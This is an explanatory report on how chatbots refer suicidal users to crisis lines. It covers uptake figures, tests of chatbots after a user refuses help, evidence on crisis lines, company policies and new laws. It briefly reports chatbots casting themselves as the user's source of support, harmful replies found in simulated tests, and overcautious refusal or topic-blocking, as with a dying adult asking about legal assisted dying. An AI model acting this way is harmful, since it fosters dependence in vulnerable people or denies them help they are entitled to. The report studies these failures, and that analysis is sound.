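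About a third of reluctant people in both groups pressed the "helpline" button, even though so few test-takers normally reach the contact page. These participants had volunteered for a study and finished it, so they may have been unusually cooperative. But a plain choice with a direct link could matter more than the wording around it. ChatGPT's one-click messages are more like that button than like a printed phone number.

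### Why people don't make contact

In the Koko trial, the most common reasons among people who didn't expect to use a crisis service were that they just wanted to chat (53.1%), didn't want anyone to call the police (42.5%) or found their thoughts too intense (30.7%). Fewer said they didn't trust professionals (19.7%) or had no phone (13.7%). People could choose more than one reason.

The Dutch participants had to choose a single reason for not using the helpline. The most common, given by 27%, was that their problems weren't serious enough, even though all of them had scored in the severe range. Another 21% didn't think the helpline could help, and 19% were scared to talk about their feelings. Koko's users had given a reason similar to the most common one in earlier feedback, saying they weren't in danger and could manage alone. Koko's researchers left this reason off their menu because they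 couldn't know whether the user was wrong and didn't want to seem dismissive.

In a survey described in Maxwell School's *Understanding Factors Associated with 911 and 988 Use in Mental Health Crises*, 87.1% of respondents had at least one concern about 988, commonly police involvement, forced hospitalisation or fees. People with suicidal ideation were much less willing than others to use it. Even among suicidal people who had called crisis lines, 40% named fear of hospitalisation as a barrier, according to a study cited by Jaroszewski and colleagues. A chatbot can explain that a police visit is rare, but it shouldn't promise that one will never happen.

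Bad past experiences probably explain some of the distrust of professionals and some of the belief that a helpline can't help, but neither trial included questions about them. A short factual message is unlikely to persuade someone whose last call went badly, and a different service may suit them better.

Some people dislike talking on the phone. More than three-quarters of those who contact Crisis Text Line, an American text service, are under 25, according to EdSurge (2023). In Koko's control group, 14.4% of those who answered the follow-up said they had used Crisis Text Line, and 4.6% said a suicide hotline. Someone who has chosen to type to a chatbot may well prefer to type to a counsellor, so it makes sense to offer the text or chat option first.

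*Human-in-the-Loop Suicide Risk Detection and Clinical Escalation*, an October 2026 study of a mental health chatbot supported by clinicians, found that most users who screened positive for suicide risk were already receiving psychiatric care. Unless the danger is immediate, their own clinician may be a better person to contact than a stranger on a crisis line.

### After the user says no

Since so many people are reluctant, a chatbot should expect users to decline its first referral. Nepal and colleagues tested how chatbots respond when this happens. Their simulated user disclosed suicidal thoughts, then declined outside help for as long as the chatbot kept recommending it, up to ten times. The user then changed the subject to medieval history to test whether the chatbot would raise the matter again.

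The 17 chatbots gave nearly the same first reply but diverged once the user began refusing help. On average, Gemini 3.7 Flash was still recommending outside help after 9.94 refusals, and Claude Opus 5.5 after 0.01. The table shows five chatbots from across this range. The middle three columns give percentages of replies while the user was refusing, and the other two give percentages of conversations.

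| Chatbot | Still referring after ten refusals | Asked about safety | Offered to keep talking | Asked what stood in the way of help | Referred again after the change of subject |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 99.3 | 2.0 | 0.7 | 2.1 | 99.3 |
| GPT-6 Sol | 26.0 | 97.0 | 97.7 | 1.0 | 82.7 |
| ChatGPT's default model | 0.0 | 98.4 | 100.0 | 0.8 | 34.0 |
| GLM 5.3 | 0.0 | 79.9 | 96.7 | 12.2 | 8.0 |
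| Claude Opus 5.5 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 |

When users refused a referral, Gemini repeated it and did little else. Claude stopped repeating it at once, asked whether the user was safe, and usually returned to the referral later. Nepal and colleagues consider it hard to justify dropping the subject after one refusal. However, their measure ends at the first reply without a referral, so a chatbot that asks about the user's safety before returning to the referral scores the same as one that gives up. Nobody yet knows which approach leads more people to get help.

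More worryingly, the chatbots that stopped referring sooner were also much more likely to present themselves as the user's source of support (a correlation of −0.80). Someone who says the chatbot is the only one they can talk to may take this as agreement. Newer versions also stopped referring sooner than older ones in all five product lines where the researchers could compare them, though the change was tiny for the two Claude lines because both were already near zero.

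The chatbots kept up the referral for only 1.26 more refusals when the user had expressed an intention to act than when the user had a passive wish to be dead. The difference was clearer after the change of subject, when the chatbots returned to the referral in 68% of the conversations about intent and 40% of those about passive thoughts.

Of 8,818 replies that urged outside help after a user refused it, only 173 (2.0%) asked why. Without knowing the reason, a chatbot can't tailor its referral to a user who fears the police, hates phone calls or has tried the service before. The Dutch trial suggests that a tailored answer may not be enough, but a conversation could still do better than one fixed paragraph because the user can reply.

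All of these findings come from one scripted user who never explained or softened a refusal. The researchers also used a developer interface, so the companies' own apps may respond differently.

### Following 1,000 users through the chain

A rough calculation shows which steps matter most. Suppose 1,000 people tell a chatbot about suicidal thoughts, some plainly and some through hints, and the chatbot gives a scripted referral.

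| Step | Rate | People | Where the rate comes from |
|---|---|---|---|
| See a referral | 90% | 900 | Assumption: nearly 100% for plain statements, fewer for hints |
| See a number that works in their country | 95% | 855 | Assumption for an app with up-to-date local details |
| Read it and make contact | 16.1% | 138 | Koko control group, counting people who didn't answer as not using a service |
| Subtract those who would have made contact anyway | 7.5% of the 855 | 74 | Assumption, explained below |
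| Get an answer | 90% | 67 | Assumption |

Reading the message and making contact are in one row of the table because Koko's figure covers everyone who was shown the list, whether or not they read it.

The 7.5% is a guess with some support. MindSite News' *Are We Reaching People in Crisis* (2026) describes a national survey in which fewer than one in five American adults who sought help in a mental health crisis had called 988. The 7.5% comes from assuming that half of the chatbot's users would have sought help without the referral, and that 15% of those would have chosen a crisis line.

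On these figures, the referral leads to 67 extra conversations with a crisis line per 1,000 users. That would be worthwhile for a message that costs almost nothing, but it would not change whether the other 900 or more users talked to a crisis line.

The estimate of 67 is very sensitive to some of the inputs. If only five in 23 users first saw a number for the right country, as in Pichowicz's test, and nobody corrected the wrong numbers, it would fall to 15. If instead 12% would have made contact anyway, it would fall to about 32. The search advertisement gives the lowest estimate. At its rate of 0.61%, only about five of the 855 would call at all, so the gain could not exceed about five.

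Uptake limits the total more than the other steps do. If every user saw a correct number and every call got an answer, but uptake stayed at 16.1%, the gain would rise from 67 to 86. If uptake rose to the 20.5% of Koko's other group and nothing else changed, the gain would rise to 100. Developers have more to gain from reducing users' reluctance than from perfecting how they display the number, provided that a study counting actual contacts, rather than asking users about them, confirms Koko's result.

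A company could test this without withholding help from anyone. It could randomly show some users a phone number and others a direct link to a text or chat counsellor, then have the crisis service count how many people from each group make contact. People who would have made contact anyway would be equally common in both groups, so the company wouldn't need to estimate their number to compare the two.

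## What crisis lines do for the people who reach them

If a scripted referral leads 67 more users in every 1,000 to talk to a crisis line, its value depends on what those conversations do for them. Many studies have found that callers are less distressed by the end of a call. Researchers know much less about how calls affect people in the following weeks, and very little about whether they reduce deaths.

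### What happens on a call, text or chat

The paid counsellors and volunteers who answer crisis lines listen, ask about suicide and try to judge how likely the caller is to act. They help the caller work out how to stay safe and what to do if suicidal thoughts return. Gould, Lake and colleagues (2025), in *National Suicide Prevention Lifeline (Now 988 Suicide and Crisis Lifeline)*, interviewed suicidal callers to American lines. Of these callers, 73% remembered agreeing on a plan for staying safe after the call, 67% a plan for any future crisis, and 49% a referral to mental health services. In Britain, participants in an evaluation of Samaritans valued being able to talk in confidence without official services stepping in uninvited.

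Some lines also call people back. 988 Lifeline (2022) encourages centres to phone patients who have just left a psychiatric ward, because their risk of suicide is highest in the first week. Spahn and colleagues describe a study of 550 people who received follow-up calls, in which about 80% of those interviewed believed the calls had prevented their suicide.

In rare cases, a counsellor sends emergency services without the caller's consent. According to *Helping Callers to the National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2016), the American network tells counsellors to do this only if no less invasive step would keep the caller alive. The study covered 491 callers whom counsellors judged to be at imminent risk. *The Effectiveness of Crisis Line Services* (Hoffberg, Stearns-Yoder and Brenner, 2020) reports that about three-quarters of them cooperated in keeping themselves safe, and that counsellors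 sent emergency services to the other quarter without their cooperation. The odds of a counsellor doing so were more than twice as high for volunteers as for paid staff.

That quarter applies only to the most dangerous calls. An ordinary caller's chance of an uninvited visit is far lower, and Koko told its users that it was under 1%. But someone close to acting, who has the most to gain from calling, also has the most reason to expect a visit.

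### How suicidal callers fare

*An evaluation of crisis hotline outcomes. Part 2* (2007) studied suicidal callers at eight American crisis centres in 2003 and 2004. Counsellors asked 1,085 callers about their intent to die, hopelessness and psychological pain near the start of the call and again at the end. All three fell during the call. When the researchers reached 380 of the callers within about three weeks, hopelessness and pain had fallen further, but intent to die had not.

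*Hotline Evaluation and Linkage Project Category II* (Kalafat, Gould and Munfakh, 2005) reports that, of those 380 people, 43.2% had had suicidal thoughts since the call, 7.4% had made plans and 2.9%, or 11 people, had attempted suicide. The figures for all callers were probably higher, because the people researchers reached had been at lower risk than those they missed, and counsellors had left some callers out of the study at the start because their risk was too high. Among callers who received a new referral to mental health care, 35% had attended or arranged an appointment by the follow-up.

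In the 2025 study, Gould and her colleagues asked more direct questions of 437 suicidal adults who had called one of 12 centres between April 2020 and August 2021. The interviews took place on average 13 days after the call. Of those interviewed, 97.7% said the call had helped, including 71.7% who said it had helped a lot. When asked how far the call had stopped them from ending their lives, 88.1% answered "a little" or "a lot". Even so, 40.8% had had suicidal thoughts since the call.

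The 88.1% figure depends a good deal on how the question was worded. In the earlier study, interviewers asked only how the call had helped, and just 14% of suicidal callers volunteered that it had kept them from harming or killing themselves. Callers may not think to mention even something this important unless asked, but they may also agree too readily when a sympathetic interviewer suggests it.

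The 2025 sample also leaned towards people who had had good calls. Counsellors chose whom to invite, and invited nobody who had needed emergency services. Of the callers they invited, 77% agreed to be contacted, and the researchers interviewed about 70% of the eligible callers they then selected. The overall response rate was about 54%. If the calls had helped none of the people who weren't interviewed, the share who were helped would fall from 98% to about 53%. The true share is surely closer to 98%, but the survey can't show how close.

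Samaritans commissioned a similar study of its helpline, published in 2020. Volunteers at 24 branches recruited callers and asked them to rate their distress out of ten. Average distress was significantly lower at the end of the call than at the start. In a survey a week later, seven in ten said they felt better and that the call had contributed.

Results for text and chat services are similar but slightly less positive. Spahn and colleagues' review covers seven studies of text-based services. The largest drew on surveys of 13,130 people who used the American network's chat service. Two-thirds of the suicidal users found the chat helpful, and 45% felt less suicidal at the end. The one clear exception was a Dutch forum where suicidal people wrote to one another under a moderator's supervision. Of its users, 35% felt better afterwards, 12% felt worse and most of the rest noticed no change.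 The benefit seems to depend on having a trained person reply.

Callers were positive about crisis lines, but the research on them has serious weaknesses. Hoffberg and colleagues found 33 studies published between 1990 and 2018 and rated 80% of them at high risk of bias. Only two were randomised trials, and neither compared a crisis line with no crisis line. Spahn and colleagues call the newer evidence robust, but they did not grade the studies they included, so their review adds similar results without resolving the concerns about quality.

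### 988 since 2022

In July 2022 the American network replaced its ten-digit number with 988, and the federal government spent about $1.5 billion on the change. Use has grown ever since. Pew Charitable Trusts' *4 Years Later, 988 Suicide & Crisis Lifeline Shows Successes and Opportunities* (2026) counts more than 23 million contacts, including 15 million calls, 4 million texts and 3 million chats. KFF's *988 Enters Its Fourth Year as Demand Grows* (2026) reports that volume in March 2026 was 15% higher than a year earlier and nearly 50% higher than two years earlier. By mid-2025 the network was answering about 91% of contacts, up from about 70% before 988 launched.

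These figures measure how busy the service is. The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) reports that the agency responsible for 988 mainly tracks the line's volume, answer rate and speed of answering. The Pew Charitable Trusts add that centres don't know what happens to people after the call. Pew also says that 98% of callers found 988 helpful, but that figure comes from Gould and colleagues' interviews about calls that all took place before 988 existed. Gould and colleagues argue, reasonably, that the result still applies because the centres and their methods have barely changed.

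The first serious attempt to link the 988 crisis line to a change in suicide deaths appeared in April 2026. Vishal Patel of Harvard Medical School and his colleagues used death records since 1999 to forecast suicides among people aged 15 to 34. HealthDay's *Launch of 988 Lifeline Tied to Drop in Suicides* (2026) reports that 35,529 suicides were recorded in this group from July 2022 to December 2024, 4,372 (11%) fewer than the forecast of 39,901.

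A forecast based on a long upward trend will be too high if the trend turns for any reason, so the researchers looked for evidence linking the lower number of suicides to 988 in particular. In the ten states where answered calls grew most (by 146%), suicides were 18.2% below the forecast. In the ten where calls grew least (by 24%), they were 10.6% below. Among people aged 65 and over, who use the line less, they were only 4.5% below, according to *Since the 988 suicide and crisis lifeline rollout in 2022*. ScienceAlert's *The 988 Hotline Is Saving Thousands of Lives, US Study Suggests* reports that England saw no similar change. Samaritans was answering calls in England throughout, so that comparison is about the effect of launching 988, not the effect of having a crisis line.

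The comparison between states is the most persuasive part, but it is weaker than it looks. Nationally, suicides were 11% below forecast, and the ten states where calls grew fastest pull that average up. Unless the state forecasts are inconsistent with the national one, the shortfall in the 30 middle states must have averaged less than the 10.6% in the ten states where calls grew least. If 988 prevented suicides, the shortfall should have risen steadily with call growth, but only the top ten states stand out.

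Those states may have differed in other ways too. KGOU's *Youth suicide rates declined after launch of 988 suicide hotline, study says* (2026) reports that states were also paying for local crisis services, such as mobile teams that visit people. PhillyVoice's *Suicide deaths among young people fell after 988 lifeline debuted* (2026) cites outside experts who suggest that prevention programmes in schools and the end of the pandemic played a part. American suicides at all ages fell from 2022 to 2024 but rose by nearly 250 in 2025, even as contacts with 988 kept growing, according to KFF's *Early Data Show Uptick in Suicide Deaths in 2025* (2026). It seems likely that 988 prevented some deaths among young people, but nobody knows how many of the 4,372 fewer deaths than expected were due to it.

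### Why the evidence on deaths is so weak

No ethics committee would allow a trial that answered some callers and turned others away. Even a permissible trial would need to be very large. In Hong Kong, older men who had used a helpline had a yearly suicide rate of 86.3 per 100,000. At that rate, a trial would need roughly 400,000 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a one-fifth fall in suicides within a year. American lines receive millions of contacts a year, so sample size is less of an obstacle than anonymity, which prevents researchers from looking up what happened to people who never gave a name.

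Comparing callers with everyone else can't show whether a crisis line helps, because people call when they are in trouble. In the Hong Kong study, the only one that Hoffberg and colleagues rated at low risk of bias, the suicide rate among helpline users was 2.6 times that of the city's older population. Because the users chose to call, this difference doesn't show that the helpline raised the risk, and good outcomes among callers can't by themselves be credited to the call either.

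*National Suicide Prevention Lifeline* (2014) cites a 1997 analysis by David Lester of 14 studies that compared regional suicide rates with the presence of prevention centres. He found a preventive effect overall, though not in every study. Like most research on the Werther effect, these studies are ecological. They compare regions rather than individuals, so they can't identify who called.

Follow-up studies also tend to lose callers at higher risk. In a Chinese study, *Risk factors for subsequent suicidal acts among 12–25-year-old high-risk callers*, researchers reached 1,656 of 2,000 young callers at least once over a year, an unusually high follow-up rate. Of those reached, 16.8% had attempted suicide or otherwise acted on suicidal thoughts. The callers they couldn't reach had more often reported high suicidal intent at the start of the call.

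Distress also tends to ease without help. *Effectiveness of Online Self-Help for Suicidal Thoughts* reports a Dutch randomised trial with 236 participants, in which scores for suicidal thoughts fell by 4.5 points among people who used a self-help programme and by 2.3 points among those still waiting for it. Without the waiting group, the researchers would have credited the programme with about twice its real effect.

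A similar correction probably applies to the two-week results from crisis lines. It applies less to changes during a call, because severe distress doesn't usually lift that quickly on its own. Callers may overstate their improvement to someone who has just been kind to them, but studies in which outsiders listened silently also found improvement on average. It is therefore fair to conclude that a call usually lowers distress for a while. The most dangerous part of a crisis is often short, so temporary relief could save a life, but no study has followed callers closely enough to confirm this.

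### Bad calls, long waits and missing lines

Outcomes vary considerably around the average. Listeners to 1,206 calls to centres in Quebec judged that the suicidal danger fell in 16% of them, rose in about 8% and did not change in 76%.

Some calls go badly wrong. Hoffberg and colleagues describe a study in which researchers listened to 1,431 calls to an American network in 2003 and 2004. In 15.6% of them the helper fell below a minimum standard, for instance by showing no empathy or respect. Helpers never asked half of the callers about suicidal thoughts. In four calls the helper told a suicidal man to go ahead, and in two the researchers had to start an emergency rescue because the helper had failed to.

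Training has probably improved crisis lines since. The better of the two randomised trials introduced a training course to the network's centres at different times and monitored 1,507 calls. The odds that a caller seemed less suicidal by the end of the call were 1.74 times as high when the counsellor had been trained. By 2014, counsellors at Californian centres in the national network asked about current suicidal thoughts in 77% of calls, compared with 52% at centres outside it.

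Waiting is a more common problem. About one in 11 contacts with 988 still ends before anyone answers. In a survey cited by Pew Charitable Trusts, 71% of the centres that replied reported staffing difficulties. KFF found in data up to March 2024 that callers to 988's specialist services waited longer and gave up more often than callers to the main line. The federal government closed one of those services, for LGBTQ+ callers, in the summer of 2025, according to KIOS's *Suicide rates have dropped since the 2022 launch of the 988 line* (2026). A chatbot should be ready for a user who comes back and says nobody picked up.

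LifeLine International's *The Benefits of Investment in Crisis Support Services* (2026) estimates that crisis support services exist in 138 countries, home to almost two-thirds of the world's population. For the third or more who live elsewhere and have no line to call, a chatbot has to suggest something else, such as a doctor, a relative or an international service.

### Holding chatbots to the same standard

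The best-known figure about crisis lines is open to three objections that critics would rightly raise against a similar claim from a chatbot company. If the company interviewed 437 suicidal users two weeks after a conversation and announced that 98% had found it helpful, critics would object that it had picked the users, that unhappy ones had dropped out and that there was no control group.

Some of the research on both sides also has ties to the organisations whose services or products it evaluates. The organisation that runs the American network held the contract for Gould and colleagues' study and employed one of the study's authors. Samaritans commissioned its own evaluation, and the developers of Jaspr Health, a tablet app for suicidal hospital patients, tested their own product.

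| | Crisis lines | Chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Distress straight afterwards | Falls on average in many studies without control groups | Fell among hospital patients using Jaspr Health |
| Randomised evidence | Counsellors with and without extra training, 1,507 calls | Jaspr Health and usual care, 31 patients |
| Serious failures | 15.6% of monitored calls below a minimum standard in 2003–04 | At least one harmful behaviour in 47% of simulated conversations with the best performer in the Singapore test |
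| Effect on deaths | Possibly protective, on indirect evidence | Unknown |

The Jaspr Health trial had a stronger design than any of the before-and-after studies of crisis lines because it included a comparison group. But it was too small and too closely supervised to justify confidence in a general-purpose chatbot. The failure rates in the table aren't comparable, because real callers differ from simulated ones and a single lapse in a 20-turn conversation is a lower threshold for failure than an unacceptable call.

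Crisis lines have more evidence behind them than chatbots do, but the quality of that evidence is only modestly better. The better reason to refer someone to a crisis line is that a counsellor can do things a chatbot can't, such as send an ambulance or call back the next day. That reason is strongest when the danger is immediate. Nobody has compared a good chatbot conversation with a call to a crisis line for users with passing thoughts of suicide, so it would be wrong to assume that either is better for them.

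Chatbot developers also have less excuse than crisis lines for weak evidence, because they can test software without turning callers away. Researchers have already run randomised trials of online programmes with suicidal people. In an Australian trial, *Effectiveness of a Web-Based Self-Help Program for Suicidal Thinking*, 418 people used either a programme about suicidal thoughts or a control programme, and a crisis line phoned anyone whose answers showed high risk. Suicidal thinking was no less severe in the first group than in the control group after the programme, six months later or a year later, which a survey of satisfied users would probably not have shown.

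## What companies and laws require, and who should decide

New York has required companion chatbots to refer suicidal users to a crisis service since November 2025, and California since January 2026. Neither law covers much else in the conversation. Whether a chatbot asks directly about suicide, keeps talking or alerts a parent depends mostly on its maker's rules, which the maker can change.

### OpenAI's rules

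OpenAI publishes its rules in the Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave. Each instruction has a level of authority. Nobody outside OpenAI can override a root-level instruction, but a user or a business building on the model can explicitly change a user-level instruction, which is only a default.

At root level, OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) forbids the model to encourage or enable self-harm and requires it to tell users in distress that help exists, and to advise them to get it immediately if they are in imminent danger. Both rules apply even when someone only hints at suicide. For the rest of the conversation, the user-level guidance is to acknowledge the person's feelings, help them feel heard, avoid normalising harmful behaviour, and never change the subject or quit the conversation.

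A business could therefore build an app on OpenAI's model and tell it to stop talking once it has given a hotline number, apparently without breaking a root-level rule. OpenAI doesn't recommend this. In one of its examples of an unacceptable reply, the model says it isn't a therapist and gives the hotline number. OpenAI's example of a correct reply acknowledges the person's feelings, suggests talking to someone they trust and lists two crisis services, but it doesn't ask whether the person might act now or invite them to keep talking.

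OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, published on 29 October 2026, reorganised the Model Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, the blogger thezvi found the levels of authority essentially unchanged from the previous version, though the new text puts less emphasis on physical harm when explaining the purpose of root-level rules. He considers the two versions similar in practice, so the rules on self-harm have probably survived in substance. OpenAI acknowledges that its models do not yet fully follow the Model Spec, according to CNA's *OpenAI says human intent at center of updated AI model guidelines*.

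OpenAI has also tried to detect risk that builds gradually. *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) describes "safety summaries", which are short notes about earlier warning signs. ChatGPT keeps these notes for a limited time and uses them only when there is a serious safety concern. OpenAI reports that its updates improved safe responses by 50% in long conversations about suicide and self-harm. It doesn't give the starting rate, so the figure could mean a rise from 40% to 60% or from 60% to 90%.

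Digital Trends reports a later figure that is easier to interpret. In long simulated conversations about self-harm, OpenAI's newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses, up from 86% for an earlier model. If every reply had an independent 1% chance of breaking the policy, about 18% of 20-reply conversations would contain at least one such reply. At the earlier model's 14% failure rate, about 95% would. Failures probably cluster in certain conversations, so the true shares are probably lower. OpenAI wrote the policies it tested against, and GPT-5.5 did less well in the Singapore test, which used definitions from outside OpenAI.

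OpenAI's *Updating Model Spec with teen protections* describes extra safeguards for teenagers, which make the model more careful about self-harm and about requests to keep unsafe behaviour secret. OpenAI also introduced parental controls in September 2025, under which trained staff review signs that a teenager may be in danger and can alert the parents. However, Bonifacic (2026), in *Child safety group calls ChatGPT for Teens an unacceptable risk*, reports that the nonprofit Common Sense Media tested the teenagers' version of ChatGPT and found that it failed in five key areas.

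### Anthropic and Google

Saltz and Leibowicz compared the companies' public policies as of February 2026. Anthropic restricts Claude to adults. The company uses a detector to trigger its crisis banner and automated audits to make Claude less likely to agree with a user's hopeless thoughts. Under Anthropic's published constitution for Claude, Claude should point people to emergency services or basic safety information when a life is at risk, whatever a business has instructed.

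Google bans outputs that promote dangerous activities, including self-harm. Its policy is for Gemini to redirect users to crisis resources, without continuing the conversation, if a message is very likely to concern suicide or self-harm. When Nepal and colleagues tested Gemini, it did keep replying, but mostly repeated the referral. OpenAI, by contrast, tells its models never to quit such a conversation. Nobody has tested which policy leaves users safer.

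Other companies specify less. Meta offers outside developers an optional safety filter for suicide and self-harm. Saltz and Leibowicz found no public policy from DeepSeek.

They also knew of no company that passed self-harm cases to the police or connected users directly to a human helper. OpenAI said in August 2025 that it didn't refer such cases to the police because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. The drawback is that someone about to harm themselves may have told only the chatbot. But some people who avoid crisis lines for fear of the police would probably stop confiding in a chatbot that might report them.

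Saltz and Leibowicz consider these policies thin compared with clinical practice. Clinicians accept a legal duty of care, whereas chatbot companies decide for themselves what they owe users. Saltz and Leibowicz cite research in which adolescents with depression or anxiety were significantly more likely to engage with care after a warm handoff than after an electronic referral, yet none of the companies offered a warm handoff. They wrote their guide for a workshop of more than 50 people, who broadly agreed that companies should not just measure their own systems against their own standards. OpenAI hosted the workshop and staff from other AI companies attended, so the criticism did not come only from outside the industry.

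### What California and New York require

California's law, SB 243, applies to chatbots that are capable of meeting a user's social needs and sustaining a relationship over many conversations. It excludes customer service bots and some video game characters. The company running a companion chatbot must:

- keep a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicidal ideation, suicide or self-harm
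- as part of that protocol, refer users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service
- publish details of the protocol on its website
- report to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention every year from July 2027, including how many referral notices it issued

If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also remind them every three hours that they are talking to an AI and should take a break. Anyone injured by a violation can sue for at least $1,000 per violation.

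New York's shorter law covers systems designed to simulate a sustained human relationship. These systems must have a protocol for making reasonable efforts to detect suicidal ideation and self-harm, and must refer users to a crisis service when they detect either. They must also remind users regularly that they are not talking to a human. Only the state attorney general can enforce the law, with penalties of up to $15,000 a day.

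It is unclear whether either law covers ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. California's definition depends on what a chatbot is capable of, so it could include a general-purpose chatbot with a good memory. New York's depends on what the chatbot is designed to do, so a company could more easily argue that its general-purpose product falls outside the law. Excluding the most widely used chatbots would leave a large gap if most conversations about suicide take place on them.

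Only some of the safe-messaging advice has become binding, even on products that the laws clearly cover:

| Advice | OpenAI, October 2025 | California | New York |
|---|---|---|---|
| Withhold method information | Fixed rule | Covered by the protocol on suicide content | Not mentioned |
| Don't encourage or normalise suicide | Fixed rule on encouragement, default on normalising | Covered only in general terms | Not mentioned |
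| Refer to a crisis service | Fixed rule to point to help, default to give crisis details | Required | Required |
| Keep talking | Default | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

Both states require a protocol and a referral, but a company can comply even if the user never reaches anyone, and it doesn't have to find out whether its referrals work.

### Whether a duty to refer rewards the scripted reply

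Companies have some incentive to focus on showing hotline numbers, because they can prove they did so with a screenshot but can't easily prove that their chatbots responded well. California's annual count of crisis notices strengthens that incentive. A company that showed a notice to every student who asked for suicide statistics would report a high number, and officials couldn't tell from it whether the company was careful or indiscriminate.

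A cautious lawyer might worry that California's law bans the whole subject of suicide, not only information about methods, because it refers to suicide content in general.

A company's lawyer could advise it to block the topic altogether. The annual reports must also describe how companies prohibit chatbot responses about suicidal ideation, and asking someone directly about suicide arguably counts as such a response. Legislators probably didn't intend to stop chatbots from asking, but a company facing damages for each violation has a reason to be cautious.

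The laws are still worth having, because companion apps gave the worst replies in the Singapore test and a required referral gives their users at least one way to reach a person. Neither law stops a company from doing more. California could give companies a better incentive by asking how many people followed the link, and by having independent testers check for both harmful answers and refusals of harmless questions.

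Lawsuits may matter more than either statute. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI in October 2026, after Florida sued in June. Bernard and Hendrix reported that the states allege the company presented ChatGPT as safe, especially for children, when it was not, and that the chatbot assisted or failed to discourage suicide. OpenAI says it has built industry-leading protections for young users. These suits, like the Garcia and Raine cases, concern what the chatbot wrote. Companies will have another reason to repeat the script if courts accept OpenAI's count of referrals in the Raine case as an answer, but the script will protect them much less if courts look at whole conversations.

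### The UK's Online Safety Act

Britain's Online Safety Act 2023 requires the services it covers to assess the risk of illegal and harmful material and to prevent illegal material, such as content encouraging suicide, from appearing. This comes closer to requiring an outcome than a duty to show a notice does, but Parliament wrote the Act for search engines and services where users share content with one another.

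In its February briefing *AI Chatbots* (2026), the charity Samaritans asked the government to bring every chatbot, including companion chatbots, within the Act. It wanted the regulator, Ofcom, to publish guidance on chatbots, act against small but risky platforms, and monitor dependence on chatbots and the harm that could follow if a company suddenly withdrew one. It also asked the government to reduce the long waits for mental health care that lead people to use chatbots. Samaritans would bar minors from using emotionally responsive companions. For adults, it would limit simulated relationships to practising particular skills, which would rule out most of what companion apps now sell.

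About a week later, the government announced that it would bring chatbots within the Act. Samaritans welcomed this as a first step that would matter only if Ofcom acted on it. The announcement did not change the law. RPC's *Ofcom publishes an explainer on the regulation of AI chatbots* (2026) explains that at the end of March a chatbot was still outside the Act if it talked only to one user at a time, didn't search multiple websites or databases, and couldn't generate pornography. Two chatbots could therefore give the same answer about suicide, but the Act might cover only the one that searched the web instead of relying on its training. Ofcom said that any extension of its powers was for the government and Parliament to decide.

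### Whose judgement should set the default

Many people in crisis won't think to change a chatbot's settings, so whoever sets the default largely decides what they read.

Public-health bodies have the strongest claim to decide how chatbots handle information about suicide methods. The harm from publicising a method shows up in national statistics but isn't visible to an individual clinician or user, and health agencies have no commercial interest in chatbots. Their claim is weaker for the rest of the conversation. For example, the World Health Organization's guide for newsrooms doesn't cover what a chatbot should do when a user turns down a crisis line.

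Clinicians know much more about asking people about suicide. They have practised it, and they are accountable for how they act on the answer. But their experience comes mainly from patients they can see and follow up, and many doctors wrongly believed that asking was dangerous. Clinicians may also have to hospitalise a patient involuntarily, which some chatbot users are trying to avoid.

People who have lived through a suicidal crisis can explain what it is like to receive these replies. Members of Samaritans' panel valued chatbots for being private, less judgemental and available at night, and some found their kind phrases calming. They also worried that a chatbot might not recognise an emergency. Everyone on such a panel has survived and is willing to talk about it, so people outside it may feel differently. People with this experience also disagree among themselves, for example over warm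 handoffs.

The case for letting companies decide is that they hold the transcripts, can compare two replies across millions of conversations, and can correct a mistake within days. OpenAI's *Our approach to the Model Spec* also argues that publishing the company's rules lets outsiders criticise and improve them. However, OpenAI's 2025 rules list protecting the company from legal and reputational harm among their goals, and the safest reply for the company may not be the best one for the user.

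OpenAI wrote in *Collective alignment* (2025) that no single person or institution should define ideal AI behaviour for everyone. It surveyed more than 1,000 people, found that they largely agreed with its rules, and changed some rules where they didn't. Such a survey is a poor way to settle this default, because most people have never been suicidal and may not know what would help.

A legislature answers to voters and can force unwilling companies to act, but it is poorly suited to writing a chatbot's replies. Legislators tend to favor duties that officials can check, which may be why California chose to count notices, and they can't revise a statute each time a new model behaves differently.

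Users should also have a say, because they know their own lives best. In a passage that thezvi quotes from the October 2026 Model Spec, OpenAI warns against a model that privately decides what someone "really" wants. OpenAI says the model should help people reflect, without treating its prediction of their eventual decision as one they have already made. That is a good rule for most choices, but users should not be able to switch off the ban on method information, because a suicidal crisis is often short. They can reasonably decide nearly everything else, such as whether to call or text, whom to tell, and whether to hear how someone else recovered.

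These claims mostly concern different decisions, so they conflict less than they seem to. Public-health evidence should determine what a chatbot withholds. Clinicians and people with lived experience should design the reply together, and companies should test it and let outsiders check the results. Legislatures should require that checking. This division works well enough when everyone agrees that the aim is to prevent a death.

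### An adult who asks about assisted dying

Suppose a woman with terminal cancer lives where assisted dying is legal and asks a chatbot whether she would qualify. Safe-messaging guidelines warn against presenting suicide as a solution to someone's problems. Some American states' laws specify that an assisted death is not suicide, but developers still have to decide whether the reasons for the safe-messaging rule apply to it.

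Samaritans, whose press guidelines contain that rule, takes no position on whether assisted dying is right or what the law should be. It says that taking a position would mean judging whose suffering is sufficient and whether people's decisions are valid, and could make callers doubt that it will listen without judgement. A chatbot that people confide in has a similar reason to stay neutral, but it can do so and still explain what the law permits.

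The possible decision-makers would approach this case differently. Public-health evidence on imitation comes mostly from reports of suicides and offers little guidance on explaining a medical procedure to a dying patient. A clinician would want to know about her pain, her mood and whether she feels like a burden. People with lived experience could include terminally ill people, people who survived a suicidal crisis, or disabled people who fear pressure to die, and these groups may give opposite advice. A company worried about lawsuits would find it easiest to refuse and show a hotline number, which would leave her question unanswered and might make her feel misunderstood.

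The legislature has the best claim to decide whether she may have this option, because it has already weighed those interests in public and set conditions. Within those conditions, the choice is hers. A developer in another country has no good reason to overrule her and the legislature by withholding the information.

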